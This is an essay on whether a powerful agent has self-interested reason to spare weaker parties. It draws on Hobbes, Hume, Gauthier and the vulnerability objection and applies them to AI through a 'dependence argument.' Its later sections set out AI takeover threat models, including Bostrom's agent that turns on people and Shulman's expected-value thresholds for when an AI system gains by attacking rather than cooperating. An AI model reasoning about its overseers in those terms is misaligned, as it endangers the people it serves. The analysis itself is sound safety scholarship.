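# Whether a powerful agent has reason to avoid harming beings on whom it does not depend

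## What does the question mean?

Moral and political philosophers have long asked why the strong should spare the weak. One old answer, which runs from Thomas Hobbes and David Hume to recent formal models of bargaining between people and artificial intelligence (AI), is that the strong do so out of self-interest, because they need or fear the weak. If that is the whole explanation, the self-interested reason for restraint disappears once the strong no longer need or fear the weak. The argument applies to any two parties of very unequal power. How much it proves depends on what "reason", "depend" and "harm" mean, and a simple case helps keep those meanings fixed.

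A settler with modern weapons lands on a small island where a few hundred people live by fishing and gardening. He has brought his own food, water and tools, so they have nothing to offer him. Their spears cannot reach him, and no other ship is coming. He would like the flat ground behind the harbour, where they keep their gardens.

### Three senses of "has reason"

Someone who asks whether the settler has a reason to spare the islanders might want to know whether sparing them serves his goals, whether he ought to spare them, or whether he will.

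The question about the settler's goals concerns instrumental reason. On the usual account, which the philosopher Sharadin sets out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. A person who wants to stay dry has such a reason to put up an umbrella, but not if the umbrella is full of holes or the person wants to get wet. So whether the settler has an instrumental reason to spare the islanders depends on what he wants and on how the island works. Sparing them promotes none of his goals if he wants only the flat ground, but it does promote one if he also wants to record their songs.

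Whether the settler ought to spare the islanders depends on normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of an act whether or not they motivate anyone. Most people would say that the deaths of several hundred islanders count heavily against an attack, whatever the settler's plans. Normative and instrumental reasons can conflict. Killing the gardeners may be a very effective way to get the gardens, but Way observes in *Instrumental Rationality* that if the means to someone's end would be wicked, he ought not to take them.

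Whether the settler will spare the islanders depends on his motivating reason, the reason he in fact acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, and it may also be her motive. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The settler, too, might do the right thing for an odd reason, sparing the islanders because he wrongly believes they have a cannon in the trees. If one of them knows the only cure for a fever he will catch next month, he also has an instrumental reason to spare her, but it does not move him because he doesn't know about it.

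Philosophers disagree about how far what an agent ought to do can differ from what serves his goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) describes a tension between three claims. The Humean theory of reasons (which Hume may not have held) says that a person has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve some desire of his. Moral rationalism says that if an act is wrong for someone, he has a reason not to do it. Moral absolutism says that some acts are wrong for anyone, whatever he wants. If massacring the islanders is wrong for the settler, then by moral rationalism he has a reason to hold back, and by the Humean theory holding back must serve some desire of his. So if he has no such desire, the massacre is not wrong for him, which contradicts absolutism.

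Philosophers have avoided the conflict among the three claims by rejecting one or another of them. Gilbert Harman rejected absolutism. Philippa Foot allowed that an act can be wrong even if the agent has no reason to avoid it. Many others, including Christine Korsgaard and Michael Smith, reject the Humean theory. Korsgaard and Smith hold that under the right conditions of rationality or full information, all agents would come to have the same motives, whatever they wanted at the start.

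### Dependence and leverage

Dependence is the extent to which an agent's success in its goals requires what another party supplies. *Power-Dependence Relations*, by the sociologist Emerson (1962), gives the classic account. A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants the things that B controls, and falls with how easily A can get them elsewhere. B's power over A equals A's dependence on B (P<sub>ba</sub> = D<sub>ab</sub>). If the settler in the island case had come for pearls that only the island's divers could bring up, his dependence on them would end if he lost interest in pearls or acquired a diving machine. The divers would lose their power over him even though nothing about them had changed, which is why Emerson treats power as a property of a relation and never of a person.

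Emerson meant his concept of dependence to cover most, if not all, forms of power. That is too broad here, because an agent can stop needing another party and stop fearing it at different times. A party's exposure to retaliation is the harm that another party can do to it. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his book on military strategy, calls this "the power to hurt" and counts it as bargaining power in its own right. A weaker party's leverage over a stronger one consists of what it can withhold and the harm it can do.

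The case of the pearl-hunting settler shows that dependence and vulnerability can occur separately. Suppose that at first he needs the islanders to dive for him, and that they could also burn his ship at night. Once he has the diving machine, he no longer depends on them, but they can still burn his ship while he sleeps. Now suppose instead that he has no machine, but moves his camp to a rock offshore and confiscates every canoe. The islanders can no longer hurt him, but he still needs them to dive. The original case is hard because the islanders have neither kind of leverage.

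Leverage also does not guarantee decent treatment. Schelling distinguishes taking what one wants from making someone give it, and points out that brute force can achieve only what requires no collaboration. The settler can seize a harbour by force, but he needs the diver's cooperation for a dive, and he might get it by paying her or by threatening her children. His dependence gives him a reason to keep her alive and diving, but that is not the same as a reason to keep her well. Fear can also lead to bad treatment, because a man who fears his neighbours has reason to placate them but also to get rid of them. Schelling recounts that the Mongols under the young Genghis Khan killed the people they defeated because they thought their own safety required it. Genghis later found that live captives were more useful, and marched them in front of his army.

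### Worse off than what?

Harm is judged against a baseline, and there are two obvious candidates. The no-interaction baseline is how well off a party would be if the other had never existed. The disagreement point is how well off it would be if cooperation between them broke down. The two are easy to confuse, and simple arithmetic shows how much that matters.

Suppose the islanders live on 10 units of food a year and the settler has 20 units of his own. If talks fail, he will raid their stores and take 6 units, leaving them 4. The islanders hide their food well, so he would lose the equivalent of 2 units in powder and time, and would end up with 24. He proposes that they hand over 5 units without a fight, which would leave them with 5 and him with 25. Both sides accept, since each does better than it would after a raid. The islanders have gained 1 unit relative to the disagreement point,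 but they have lost 5, half their food, relative to the no-interaction baseline. Measured from that baseline, the settler has harmed them through a bargain they accepted.

A standard rule for predicting bargains, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, gives exactly this deal. Under this rule, the parties settle on the division that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. If the islanders keep x units, they gain x − 4 and the settler gains (30 − x) − 24, which is 6 − x. The product (x − 4)(6 − x), which does not involve the figure of 10, is largest at x = 5.

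The islanders' only leverage is that the raid uses up 2 of his units. In the original case it uses up none, so they have no leverage. He ends up with 26, and no division of the 30 units is better for both sides than the raid, so there is nothing to negotiate. For him to lose nothing by agreeing to leave them their full 10, the raid would have to use up 6 units, as much as it brings in.

Contractarians, who derive morality from what people would agree to, disagree about the right starting point for bargaining. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their theories all posit a situation to which people return if they fail to agree, but differ about how hostile it is. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, required that nobody enter the bargaining having bettered himself by worsening the situation of others. He rejected both the outcome of non-cooperation and the outcome of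 each side's threats as starting points. Lehning (1990) explains in *Right Constraints?* that "worsening" is measured against what the other person could have expected in one's absence, so failing to make someone better off does not count. A settler who sails past islanders without sharing his medicine has not harmed them in this sense. Viminitz (2016), in *Getting the Baseline Right*, argues instead that what matters to a rational bargainer is how he would fare without an agreement, and adds that the difference can be one of life and death.

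Both measures are useful for the question of harm to the weak. The disagreement point helps to predict which terms the parties will accept, and the no-interaction baseline shows whether those terms leave the weaker party worse off than if the stronger had never arrived. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses them this way for people and AI systems, with how well off people were before AI as the human baseline. He does not claim that this baseline is the right standard of justice, and a standard of fair division would lead to different judgments of some outcomes.

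### Alignment and care

Everything so far assumes that the settler is indifferent to the islanders. Another settler might want to spare them because he cares about them, meaning that he gives weight to their welfare for its own sake. We can tell whether he does by whether he keeps feeding the divers after the pearls run out, since a man who fed them only for the pearls would stop.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals include or match people's interests. Care is one way to be aligned, but not the only one. A settler who cares only about the reef still protects what the islanders need, because they live off the reef, but he gives them no thought. An AI system's goals could likewise fit human interests without giving human welfare any weight for its own sake. Both alignment and care come in degrees, and someone who cares a little about the islanders may still take their gardens.

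Saying that an AI system has goals need not imply that it has an inner life. Mohseni adopts what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. He ascribes preferences to a system based on what it reliably does and makes no claims about its inner states.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks we can't expect every sufficiently intelligent agent to care about others. His orthogonality thesis says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant agent might want only to calculate the digits of pi. In a passage Sharadin quotes, Bostrom says such an agent might cooperate with people as long as that was the best way to get more digits, but would turn on them as soon as it expected to get more by destroying them.

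### The dependence argument

Stated in full, with its conclusion about AI, the argument runs as follows.

1. A capable agent does what best serves its goals.
2. Sparing a weaker party serves a stronger agent's goals only if the weaker party has enough leverage over the agent, or the agent's goals sufficiently include or match the weaker party's interests.
3. Where neither condition holds, harming the weaker party serves the stronger agent's goals better than sparing it, because the weaker party holds something that the agent can use.
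4. As AI systems grow more capable, people lose their leverage over them. The systems stop needing what people supply, and the costs that people can impose become small beside what the systems can produce.
5. Therefore, sufficiently capable AI systems will avoid harming people only if they are sufficiently aligned with people.

Premise 1 is a prediction about conduct based on a claim about instrumental reasons. The conclusion is not that AI systems ought to harm anyone, or that they will. Mohseni defends a closely related argument in which mutualism is at stake, meaning a relationship that leaves both parties better off than if they had not interacted. He adds a premise about selection, which is that where AI variants that keep more resources spread faster, alignment lasts only while something reliably penalises the misaligned ones.

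The rival views reject different parts of the argument. Korsgaard, Michael Smith and others who think that reason binds every agent reject Premise 1. On their view, a fully rational settler would see that he must not kill the islanders, and this would motivate him, whatever he had come for.

Premise 2 is that only leverage and alignment could make restraint worthwhile for a powerful agent. Someone will deny this if they think a selfish agent should worry about observers, about meeting a stronger agent one day, or about having misjudged its own strength. The economist Robin Hanson will, in effect, deny it too. By Mohseni's account, he trusts in a law that all parties accept, under which people could live on income from what they own even if AI systems did not share their values.

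Others accept that an independent agent has no use for the weak but deny premise 3, that it gains by harming them. Mohseni attributes this position to Matthew Barnett, who argues that an AI system which no longer needs people also has less reason to hurt them. Sharadin's paper on instrumental convergence also bears on premise 3. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to want the same means, such as resources and survival. Sharadin argues that the leading accounts of what it is to promote a goal do not support the alarming versions of this claim.

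Most of the economic and industrial optimists reject premise 4. In Mohseni's survey, the economics writer Noah Smith holds that well-paid work may remain for most people even if AI is better at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited. He makes an exception if diverting the energy people live on to computing becomes profitable. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, expects people's interest in other people to give humans a lasting advantage. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI systems to stay subservient however intelligent they become, because people set the systems' goals. If he means that people will keep control, he is denying premise 4. If he means that the systems will want what people want, his view is compatible with the whole argument and adds that the condition in the conclusion will be met.

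The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein hope that rights to contract and hold property would let people and AI systems trade to their mutual benefit. But they set aside the most capable systems, which might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them. Some well-known researchers hold views close to the conclusion. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has argued that AI will replace people unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby.

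## Why did Hobbes, Hume and Gauthier tie restraint to rough equality of power?

Premise 2 of the dependence argument holds that restraint serves a strong agent's goals only if the weak have leverage over it or it shares their interests. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon presents an early version of this view, hoping Socrates will refute it. He says people would most like to wrong others without being punished, and most dread being wronged without being able to retaliate. Most people aren't strong enough to wrong others safely, so they agree to leave one another alone and call the agreement justice. Glaucon adds that a man who could do as he pleased would be mad to join the agreement.

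Glaucon describes a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen of Lydia, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon claims that anyone with such a ring would behave much the same. The ring stops other people from catching the shepherd, but they keep some leverage over him because he still needs subjects to grow his food. Socrates eventually replies that injustice disorders a man's own soul, so he loses by it even if nobody finds out.

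In Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta, Athenian envoys make a similar argument to the leaders of Melos, a small neutral island that Athens attacked in 416 BC. The envoys say that justice comes into question only between parties of equal power, and that otherwise the strong do what they can. Since the envoys will not discuss justice, the Melians appeal to Athenian interests, warning that other neutral cities will turn against Athens and that the Athenians may one day need mercy themselves. The envoys answer that Athens's subjects would see leniency as weakness. When Melos fell, the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

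### Hobbes on equal and irresistible power

Thomas Hobbes built a political theory on the claim that nobody is in the position of the man with the ring. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that people are by nature nearly equal, since even the weakest is strong enough to kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger.

Hobbes thinks that equality of this kind makes people fight, at least at first. Everyone has about the same hope of getting what he wants, so two people who want the same thing become enemies. Each also has reason to strike first and to keep subduing others until he sees no one left who could endanger him. But an invader is always in danger from the next invader, so nobody can win for good, and everyone has reason to want peace. Fear of death is the first passion Hobbes lists as inclining people to peace.

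Peace requires covenants, and in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, chapter 15 of the same book, Hobbes defines injustice as failing to keep them. There he responds to an opponent he calls the Foole, who admits that breaking a covenant is unjust but asks why it should be against reason when it benefits the person who breaks it. The Foole is thinking mainly of a crime that benefits the criminal so much that he can afterwards ignore other people's power as well as their bad opinion of him.

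Hobbes first limits the question to cases where the other party has already kept his side of the covenant, or where some power exists to enforce it. He then points out that a lucky result does not make a reckless act reasonable, because reasonableness depends on what the agent could foresee. In a state of war, no one can hope to save himself by his own strength or wit without allies. Someone who breaks a covenant shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. No group that understood this would take him in or keep him, and he cannot reasonably stake his life on others failing to understand it. Hobbes argues similarly against seizing a throne by rebellion, since the attempt will probably fail and, if it succeeds, will teach others to try.

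This is a good reply to anyone who needs confederates. It gives no reason to an agent who could defend itself alone, since such an agent would lose nothing by being excluded. The reply also covers only people with whom the agent has made a covenant. The settler in the island example has made none with the islanders and has no use for one.

Some of Hobbes's other laws of nature seem to offer the weak more, but he defends these too as ways to avoid war. One forbids revenge that serves no future good, and Hobbes calls hurting people without reason cruelty. Another condemns a man who holds on to things that he does not need but others do. Hobbes also allows that nature may have made people unequal. He argues that they must still acknowledge one another as equals, because people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. This argument protects weaker people whose refusal to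 make peace would trouble the stronger party, but the islanders' refusal would hardly affect the settler.

In *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes explains what follows from real inequality of power. By nature everyone has a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else, and people give that right up only because they cannot enforce it. If a man had irresistible power, there would be no reason for him not to rule at his own discretion. Hobbes holds that only God has such power, and that God's right to afflict people comes from this power and not from having created them. In his example, Job's friends looked for a sin that would explain Job's suffering, but God answered Job by pointing to his own power.

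A right in this sense is a liberty, meaning that nothing obliges its holder to refrain. Hobbes does not claim that irresistible power gives anyone a reason to afflict people, and the ruler he imagines defends his subjects as well as governing them. So chapter 31 supports premise 2 but leaves open premise 3, that the strong gain by harming the weak.

### Hume's powerless creatures

In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argues that the rules of justice, mainly those of property and promises, exist because they are useful. He imagines situations in which the rules would be useless and asks whether they would still bind anyone. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would bother to divide it up. People who loved their neighbours as themselves would not need property either. But after a shipwreck, a man may seize whatever will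 keep him alive. The rules are useful in ordinary life because it falls between these extremes.

Hume then varies the balance of power by imagining a species of creatures living among us who could reason, but who were so much weaker in body and mind that they could not resist us or, however badly we provoked them, "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but that justice, strictly speaking, would not restrain us at all. They could own nothing against our will and would have to give up anything we wanted at once, and only our compassion and kindness would hold us back. Hume would not call this arrangement a society, because society supposes a degree of equality. He argues that justice would have no place in it because we would never suffer any inconvenience from using a power so firmly established, so restraints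 on that power would be useless.

They would not be useless to the creatures, of course, who would benefit a great deal from secure possessions. Hume's conclusion follows only if a rule of justice has to be useful to both sides. The economist Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, reconstructs the theory in a way that makes this explicit. He works from Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, which he considers the deeper book. On his reading, a rule is a convention in Hume's sense if four things are common knowledge:

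1. Everyone follows the rule.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to follow it.
3. Everyone prefers to follow it as long as the others do.
4. Everyone prefers general observance of the rule to having no rule at all.

A rule that protected the creatures' property would fail conditions 3 and 4 for any master who thought only of his own gain. He can already take what he likes without losing anything, and the rule would stop him from taking it.

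The gentle usage that Hume requires is an obligation of humanity, and Sugden points out that such obligations need not be weaker, for Hume, than obligations of justice. A father must care for his children, for example, and a rich man must give some of what he can spare to people in need. In Hume's day the law required every British parish to support its destitute. The two kinds of obligation differ in what makes us feel obliged. We naturally sympathize with people who suffer, whereas respect for property begins with a convention that serves everyone's interest.

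In Hume's example, the creatures' only protection is our compassion. In the terms of the dependence argument, they have no leverage and must rely on care. Nothing in the example would give a master without compassion a motive to spare them.

Hume then applies the example to real cases. He says that people plainly stand in this position towards animals, and leaves it to others to decide how far animals can reason. He writes that the great superiority of Europeans over the native peoples of America "tempted us to imagine" that the same was true there, and led Europeans to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. The word "imagine" suggests that he thought the Europeans were wrong about their position. But he doesn't explain why, and Sugden finds it hard to see how Hume would have supported the charge of injustice. If the answer is that the native peoples could resist after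 all, the charge weakens as the colonists' weapons improve, which is hard to accept when the charge concerns a massacre.

Hume describes a different kind of power in his remarks on women. In many nations, he says, men have reduced women to something like slavery, and men acting together are strong enough to keep them there. But women are commonly able to break up this alliance through persuasion and charm, and so come to share in the rights of society. Although these women could not defeat the men in a fight, they have power because individual men want something from them and can defect from the coalition. They would have no such power over an agent that acted alone and wanted nothing.

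The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment* (1980), believes that Hume had women in mind from the start. His *Treatise* named only two conditions of justice, moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness. But it also discussed the special duties of chastity that social conventions impose on women, which raised the question of whether women were parties to those conventions or men had simply imposed them. Baier thinks Hume added a third condition in the *Enquiry* for this reason. The condition, which she calls a modified Hobbesian one, is a measure of equality in the ability to make others feel one's resentment.

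Baier emphasizes the creatures' resentment, which shows how much they have in common with us. They understand commands, give up possessions and resent their inferior position, so they can have a grievance but lack the means to act on it. She also sees a gap in Hume's argument. He seems to assume that beings who take no part in making a convention cannot benefit from it, yet children have rights under laws that only adults make. She thinks the most charitable reading is that the powerless cannot depend on the conventions of the powerful to protect them. On that reading, the strong may choose to protect the weak by law, but the interests that lead them to make laws for one another do not require it.

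Even among equals, Hume did not insist that justice is always in a person's interest. He imagines a "sensible knave" who generally keeps the rules but cheats when he can profit without noticeably damaging society. As Sugden remarks, Hume does not dispute in the *Enquiry* that the knave would profit. David Gauthier later tried to show that the knave and Hobbes's Foole are both mistaken.

### Rawls's circumstances and Gauthier's bargain

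John Rawls took up Hume's conditions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which lists the "circumstances of justice", the normal conditions under which cooperation among people is both possible and necessary. People share a territory, resources are moderately scarce, and people have different plans for their lives. They are also similar enough in physical and mental powers that no one can dominate the rest. Everyone is vulnerable to attack, and others can join forces to block anyone's plans.

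For Rawls, these circumstances determine when questions of justice arise, but not how to answer them. He has the parties choose principles behind a veil of ignorance, which hides from each how strong or talented he is. Rawls remarked that dividing goods by what each party can threaten is not a conception of justice (quoted in Van Schoelandt 2022, *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*). Still, he assumed that all the citizens can cooperate over a complete life. He set aside severe permanent disabilities, and said that no account of justice should be expected to cover every case of right and wrong.

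Gauthier uses no veil of ignorance, so the people in *Morals by Agreement* know exactly what they have to offer. They want only to satisfy their own preferences, but he hopes to show that they would still have reason to accept moral constraints, because directly pursuing individual advantage often leaves everyone worse off than they need be. Suppose two farmers can help each other with the harvest. Each cell gives the first farmer's payoff, then the second's.

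| | Second farmer helps | Second farmer stays home |
|---|---|---|
| First farmer helps | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First farmer stays home | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each farmer does better by 1 if he stays at home, whatever the other does. If both reason this way, each gets 1, although each could have had 2.

Gauthier calls someone who always reasons like this a straightforward maximiser. A constrained maximiser helps people she expects will help her, if mutual help leaves her better off than mutual refusal, and treats everyone else as a straightforward maximiser would. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, outlines the argument that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser because, in dealings with other constrained maximisers, the disposition gives the highest payoff anyone can in practice attain. Gauthier argues that once someone has the disposition, it is rational for her to act on it even when cheating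 would give her a higher payoff.

The argument is easy if everyone can see everyone else's disposition, because constrained farmers then work together and get 2 each, while straightforward ones find no partners and get 1. Gauthier makes the weaker assumption that people can tell one another's dispositions only some of the time. Let *r* be the proportion of farmers who are constrained, *p* the chance that two constrained farmers recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a straightforward farmer fools a constrained one. With the payoffs above, a constrained farmer can expect 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* from meeting a random farmer, and a straightforward one can expect 1 + 2*rq*. Constrained farmers therefore do better only if *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/*r*. If half the farmers are constrained, they must recognise one another more than three times as often as straightforward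 farmers fool them. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, constrained farmers expect 1.3 and straightforward ones 1.2. If *q* rises to 0.3, constrained farmers expect 1.25 and straightforward ones 1.3.

Many philosophers doubt the last step of the argument, since a person might benefit from being the sort who keeps agreements and still benefit from breaking this one. But even if Gauthier is right, the argument gives no one a reason to spare the powerless. Suppose that the first farmer needs no help, and that his neighbour can neither help nor harm him. He gets more by taking her crop than by leaving it, whatever she does. Mutual restraint is then worse for him than no restraint, so a constrained maximiser in his place would take the crop. Gauthier accepts this early in his book, where he says that people benefit from horses without cooperating with them, and that among unequals one party may do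 best by coercing the other, in which case his theory gives that party no reason to refrain.

Gauthier's proviso forbids bettering oneself by worsening others and, as Lehning reports, gives each person a sphere of exclusive control. A settler who takes the islanders' gardens plainly breaks it. Gauthier's reason for self-interested people to observe the proviso concerns the stability of bargains. People who accepted poor terms only because someone had first robbed or threatened them have no reason to keep to those terms once the threat is gone. In his example, masters free their slaves and expect them to go on serving voluntarily, but the former slaves see no reason to do so. So someone who wants willing cooperation has to start from a baseline without coercion. This reason does not apply to the settler in the original case, who does not want the islanders' cooperation, willing or otherwise.

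In a passage that Sugden quotes, Gauthier accepts that constraints derived from mutual advantage do not match the plain duties of ordinary morality, and that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale". Van Schoelandt cites Peter Vallentyne's explanation that such beings offer able-bodied adults no benefit beyond what the adults could get without their agreement. A horse is therefore excluded even though it can pull a plough, because its owner doesn't have to bargain for the work. Gauthier asks readers whose moral intuitions conflict with this to consider what weight an intuition can have if morality is to be part of the theory of rational choice.

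### The vulnerability objection

Many philosophers have replied that the intuition outweighs the theory. If justice consists of rules that benefit everyone who keeps them, people who cannot contribute have no claims of justice, though they most need its protection. Eriksson (2024) notes that this vulnerability objection has often counted as the most serious criticism of justice as mutual advantage.

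Its supporters make different points. Brian Barry thought that appeals to justice matter most where bargaining power is very unequal, so a theory of justice that doesn't apply there leaves out the most important cases. Allen Buchanan argued that who can contribute depends partly on which form of cooperation a society adopts, and that this choice is itself a matter of justice. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum argued that social contract theories fail on disability, foreigners and animals because they start by assuming that rough equals come together for mutual gain.

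Robert Goodin departs furthest from Hume. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), he argues that we have special duties to children, friends or clients because their interests are vulnerable to what we do, so the helplessness of Hume's creatures would make our duties to them stronger. Goodin can accept Hume's view of who depends on whom while disagreeing about what the stronger party therefore owes.

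Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, distinguishes two kinds of vulnerability relevant to the objection. Some people cannot add to the stock of resources, or add less than they need to live on. Others cannot threaten or inconvenience anyone, so nobody gains from their restraint. These two kinds match the two parts of leverage. She illustrates the value of restraint with two musicians who each need quiet to practise. Each contributes by staying silent while the other plays, but a musician too ill to make a noise has nothing to offer in return for silence.

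Some reply that everyone does contribute. Disability depends on surroundings, for instance, and ramps let some people who cannot walk work productively with others. Eriksson agrees, but points out that self-interested agents would build ramps only if the extra contributions were worth more to them than the cost. Others have suggested that severely disabled people contribute trust or love. Eriksson doubts that one has to be disabled to be trusting, and finds it repellent that anyone's food should depend on making a carer feel loved. If obeying the law counts as a contribution, a person's reward for it will be no greater than the damage they could do by breaking it.

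The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf gives the most developed reply to this objection, which presupposes that only those who contribute may benefit. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), he argues that a theory of mutual advantage does not need this requirement. It can deny benefits to people who could contribute but refuse, and still support those who cannot contribute.

His model, as Eriksson describes it, is a game that members of a community play repeatedly with changing partners. In each round, chance determines who is a provider, an active recipient or an inactive recipient. A provider produces a good and decides how much of it to share. An active recipient can reject the offer, which destroys the good, but an inactive recipient can do nothing. Taken alone, a round with an inactive recipient gives a selfish provider no reason to share.

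A rule about guilt and innocence changes this. Someone becomes guilty by offering an innocent partner less than half. Providers then give a guilty person nothing, and active recipients reject any offer from a guilty provider, however generous. Under this rule, a provider is better off sharing even with the helpless, because anyone who does not will be worse off in later rounds. Since the players are themselves inactive some of the time, they all do better if providers share with everyone than if providers share only with active recipients. Vanderschraaf also considers a player who meets only inactive recipients whenever he is a provider. Even this player gains from universal sharing if he is inactive more than 29.29 per cent of the time.

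The difficulty comes with people who are always inactive, as a simpler game of Sugden's illustrates. In each round one randomly chosen member of a group of workers falls sick, and the others may each pay into a collection for him. Suppose there are ten workers, one of whom can never pay, and each contribution costs the giver 1 and is worth 2 to the sick man. Over ten rounds, each worker falls sick once on average. A worker who can pay then gives 8 to his fellow contributors and 1 to the man who cannot pay, and receives 16 when he is sick himself, which leaves him 7 better off than without the scheme. If the group excluded the man who cannot pay, each contributor would be 8 better off than without the scheme.

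These numbers give both sides some support. Sugden shows that a rule which supports everyone can sustain itself. A worker who skips a payment loses his good standing until he next makes a required payment. If he skips the payment for the helpless man, he saves 1, but he has one chance in ten of falling sick in the next round and forgoing 16, an expected loss of 1.6. As long as the game is likely enough to go on, he does better to pay. Eriksson objects that self-interested workers would never have picked this rule. They would get 8 instead of 7 under a rule that left the helpless man out, and nothing prevents them from enforcing that rule. She observes that a group can sustain almost any behaviour with a suitable system of punishments.

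Her objection assumes that the group can tell who will never contribute. If it could not, it would have to help everyone or no one, and helping everyone would usually be better. She suggests that something like this may explain how people came to feel that they should share with the weak, since over most of human history it may not have been worth the trouble to sort the permanently helpless from the temporarily ill. But she thinks it is now usually easy to identify people with severe and permanent disabilities.

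Van Schoelandt separates three claims that critics tend to conflate. The first is that a system of mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable, which Vanderschraaf's model refutes. The second is that such a system does not guarantee protection. This is true, and the system's defenders have to argue that a guarantee is too much to ask. The third is that protection is improbable, which Van Schoelandt leaves to further research into when groups include people who cannot contribute. Eriksson's argument applies mainly to the third claim, and it is strong wherever people give up little by excluding others. Vanderschraaf himself worries about the opposite result, that without the contribution requirement his theory might extend justice to embryos and some animals and so include too much. Both worries are reasonable, because once others enforce a rule, self-interest can lead people to follow it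 whether it excludes the vulnerable or includes too much.

Sugden thinks the workers' motive for including the helpless man would be humanity. The contributors have set up a scheme that each of them badly needs, and it would be inhumane to shut out someone who, through no fault of his own, cannot contribute. Once they have adopted the wider rule, self-interest helps keep them to it. Sugden is not much interested in whether the result counts as justice.

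The vulnerability objection succeeds against anyone who offers mutual advantage as the whole of morality. Most people believe that the helpless have claims on us, and if they are right, a theory limited to claims backed by leverage is incomplete. Hume fills the gap with humanity, and Goodin with duties that grow with the other party's weakness. But these are normative reasons, and a purely selfish settler could accept them all and still have no goal that leaving the gardens alone would serve. Vanderschraaf describes a selfish reason to support people who can offer nothing, which is how the other members of the group will treat anyone who refuses. The settler has no such group, and Hobbes's man of irresistible power would have no cause to fear one.

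## When does a self-interested agent gain by sparing someone weaker?

Vanderschraaf's providers share with the helpless because other people will punish them if they don't. An agent whom nobody can punish might still gain by not robbing weaker people, if they make something he wants and would make less of it after being robbed.

### Raiding once or taking tribute every year

Suppose the settler's own stores run out and he has to live on what the islanders grow, which is 10 units of food a year. He could take all 10 in the first year, including the seed. The islanders would then live on fish. They would have little to plant and little reason to plant it, so he could take only 2 units in each later year. Or he could take 6 units every year and leave them 4 to eat and sow.

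Let *S* be what he gets from a full raid, *s* what he gets in each year after one, and *T* the yearly tribute. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a unit next year is worth to him now. A unit in two years is worth δ², and so on. Added up over all future years, tribute is worth *T*/(1 − δ) and a raid is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). Tribute is worth at least as much as the raid if

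δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

With these figures the threshold is (10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or 0.5. The raid brings the settler 4 more units than tribute in the first year and 4 fewer in every later year. At a discount factor of 0.5, all the later years together count as much as the first, so he is indifferent. At 0.9, tribute is worth 60 units and a raid 28. At 0.2, the raid is worth 10.5 and tribute 7.5, so he raids.

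The islanders can lower the threshold by making a raid less profitable. If they hide their food so well that finding it all takes him 2 units' worth of effort, *S* falls to 8 and the threshold to a third. They are also safer if a raid would ruin their farming. If they would recover enough for him to take 5 units a year afterwards, *s* is 5 and the threshold rises to 0.8. Once *s* is as large as *T*, he loses nothing by raiding, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough to make him spare them.

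An agent's discount factor depends on its patience and on how likely it is to collect future gains. A settler might value next year's food at 0.95 of this year's but think there is an even chance that a ship will take him home before then. He should then count next year's tribute at only 0.475, so he raids. Similarly, an agent that could live for centuries may behave like a short-lived one if it expects a rival to take its subjects or someone to switch it off.

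Even the patient settler harms the islanders. Every year he lives there, he takes 6 units out of 10 and leaves them 4, which is far less than they would have without him.

### Whether to fight at all

The settler in this example is sure to win. An agent that might lose has to compare the expected value of fighting with the value of cooperating. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman 2010) applies this comparison to AI systems. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued for instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with many different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as acquiring resources. Shulman replied that an AI system's pursuit of resources is less alarming if the system could plausibly defeat people but could not be confident of doing so.

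Suppose, for illustration, that a system values victory at 100, defeat at 0 and continued cooperation at 40. If its chance of winning is *p*, fighting has an expected value of 100*p*, so the system gains by attacking only if *p* is greater than 0.4. A system with a 30 per cent chance of winning therefore has no reason to attack, which makes it much less than 30 per cent as dangerous as one that is certain to win.

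Shulman suggested two ways to use this if nobody can build reliably safe systems. Designers could give a system wants that people can satisfy with few resources. If cooperation already brings it 95 of the 100, an attack is worthwhile only if its chance of winning is above 95 per cent. People could also credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what a system gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. In the example, raising the value of cooperation from 40 to 70 raises the required chance of winning to 70 per cent.

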